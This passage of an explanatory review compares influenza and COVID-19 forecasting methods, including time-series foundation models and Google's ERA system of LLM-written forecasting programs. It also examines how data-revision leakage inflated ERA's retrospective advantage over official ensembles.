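*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* compared types of model over a longer period, using ten years of American influenza forecasts, and found that no type was consistently best. In seasons when teams forecast flu-like illness, statistical models generally did better than machine learning and epidemic models. In the more recent seasons, when teams forecast hospital admissions, the types did not differ consistently. Ensembles did better overall.

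*Random Forest of Epidemiological Models for Influenza Forecasting* (2022) describes a method that gives the forecasts of several epidemic models to an ensemble of trees. The paper reports that the method beat the official flu ensemble when run in real time in 2022 without manual adjustment. This result covers a single season. It also provides little evidence about a random forest that sees only lagged counts, because the trees were correcting other models' forecasts.

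The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) launched RespiCast, a forecasting hub for respiratory diseases, in 2023. According to *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025), RespiCast collected forecasts of flu-like illness and acute respiratory infections for 26 countries in the winters of 2023/24 and 2024/25. These measures are based on visits to doctors, so they are not comparable with COVID-19 case counts.

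The contributors on ECDC's *Community* page include Chronos-2, the pretrained network that led the general forecasting benchmark discussed earlier. It can use other countries' series as context, and its pretraining data cannot include the outcomes because the forecasts are made before the outcomes are known.

Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, compared 17 deep-learning models for forecasting weekly flu data from ten American regions one to four weeks ahead. They used the version of each series available on the forecast date. The most accurate model was their own, which combines several pretrained forecasters. Pretraining helped most three and four weeks ahead, and it helped more when the pretraining data came from a related process, such as flu admissions, than from an unrelated one.

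Methods built on language models did worse than networks designed for numbers. Jafari and colleagues argue that turning counts into word-like units can lose information about their size and slope. They also criticise earlier studies that reported success for testing on one national series at horizons of 24 to 60 weeks, far longer than health agencies use. Their study leaves out linear regression, so it cannot show whether the best pretrained model would beat a pooled AR model. Influenza also has a yearly season and about 1,000 weekly values per region, which give a network far more repetition to learn from than COVID-19 did in 2020.

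A language model could have a different advantage because it can take in information other than counts. BioTechniques' *AI tool for forecasting infectious disease risk* describes PandemicLLM, which converts several kinds of data into input for a language model. Its developers wanted to improve forecasts when new variants or policies change the course of an epidemic. The poor results for language models came from tests that gave them only numbers, so they do not show whether adding other kinds of data would help.

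### Forecasting programs written by a language model

Google has instead used language models to write forecasting programs. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, describe Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). A language model receives the task, the data and the error measure, and writes a program. The system runs and scores the program. It then picks one of the programs written so far, favouring those with good scores and those it has rarely developed further, and prompts the language model to improve it. For the COVID-19 task, each search went through 2,000 such steps.

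ERA forecast weekly COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 American states and territories during the 2024–25 season, for the current week and the next three. For each forecast period, it chose a program using the preceding six weeks. Its only inputs were past admissions and population sizes. Its forecasts had an average WIS of 26, compared with 29 for the official ensemble, which combines the teams' submissions.

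The time order of this design is sound, but Aygün and colleagues used the figures available on 1 May 2025 for the entire season, rather than those available at the time of each forecast. The official ensemble had forecast from the first published figures, which were often wrong.

Bracher and Funk (2026) found in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* that this difference could explain almost all of the improvement. They grouped the forecasts by how much the latest admissions figure had changed after publication and divided ERA's WIS by the ensemble's. A ratio below 1 means that ERA scored better.

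| Later revision of the latest figure | Share of state-weeks | WIS ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| Over 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

Where the data were barely revised, the two were equally accurate. The nine state-weeks with the largest revisions, out of 1,430, accounted for 20% of the total difference. In a large state, a revision of 1% to 5% can involve many admissions, so leakage could explain even the 8% gain for revisions of that size. When Bracher and Funk grouped the results by the number of admissions revised, the gain was only 2% across the state-weeks with changes of ten or fewer. These results are strong evidence that most of the lead came from better information, though rerunning ERA on the original data would be the most direct test.

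Aygün and colleagues also used ERA to rebuild eight of the teams' models from short descriptions. Six of the rebuilt models scored better than the originals, but this comparison has the same flaw, because the rebuilt models used revised data and the originals did not. The two that scored worse lacked outside data that the original teams had used.

ERA then combined pairs of these methods and tried ideas from other AI tools. Fourteen of its strategies beat the official ensemble, but on only three forecast dates, all in April 2025. Because the wins cover the same three weeks, they are not independent.

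Two methods appeared most often in the successful combinations. One forecasts from historical averages for the time of year. The other is an AR model with six lags, fitted to the fourth root of the counts with the same coefficients for every state. The automated search could use any method it could program, but it repeatedly built on this pooled linear autoregression. Much of the finished program is therefore classical time-series modelling, and calling it machine learning would hide that.

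Changing the language model that writes the programs can make a bigger difference than the 11% gap between ERA and the ensemble. On an influenza task, the best validation score (lower is better) was 93.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model used in the main experiments, and 72.7 with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. These scores come from the weeks used to choose the programs, so they are somewhat optimistic, but they suggest that such a system could now do better than the 2025 results.

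### The 2025–26 season

Google Research then entered live competitions, where its forecasts could not benefit from later data revisions. It began submitting weekly influenza forecasts in November 2025 and joined the COVID-19 hub late that year. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ensemble of ERA's models consistently matched or beat the official ensembles for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). According to Bracher and Funk, the ensemble topped the leaderboards for all three. Google Research's *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* describes its ranking slightly more cautiously as "at or near the top".

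The live results are much better evidence than the retrospective study, but they come from a stronger system. The 2024–25 version selected one model for each period, while the new version combined several. The live success therefore doesn't confirm the earlier 11% gain. Bracher and Funk also warn that relative performance can vary a lot from season to season.

The official ensembles may not be fully independent benchmarks for Google's model. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists Google's model among the contributing models, alongside an ARIMA model from the National Institutes of Health. If the flu ensemble included Google's forecasts, Google's model was partly compared with itself, which would make its lead look smaller.

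None of these live results concern case counts. CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) covers hospital admissions and the share of emergency visits due to COVID-19. For the week ending 24 October 2026, the ensemble predicted about 3,600 admissions, with a 95% interval of 2,500 to 5,800. The latest reported figure was 3,800, so a persistence forecast would have been almost the same. It is hard to tell which model is better from quiet weeks like this one, and the case forecasts of 2020 and 2021 failed most badly during surges.

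The live season also does not isolate the effect of model type, because ERA's ensemble combined very different methods and benefited from an automated search that could test far more programs than most teams can. Lopez and colleagues recommend experiments that remove one feature of a forecasting system at a time and measure the effect on stable historical data. ERA could make such experiments much easier. It could build a pooled ARDL model and a neural network with the same inputs, the same number of search steps and the original data for each forecast date, then test both on every wave, including those that LNQ-ens1 missed.
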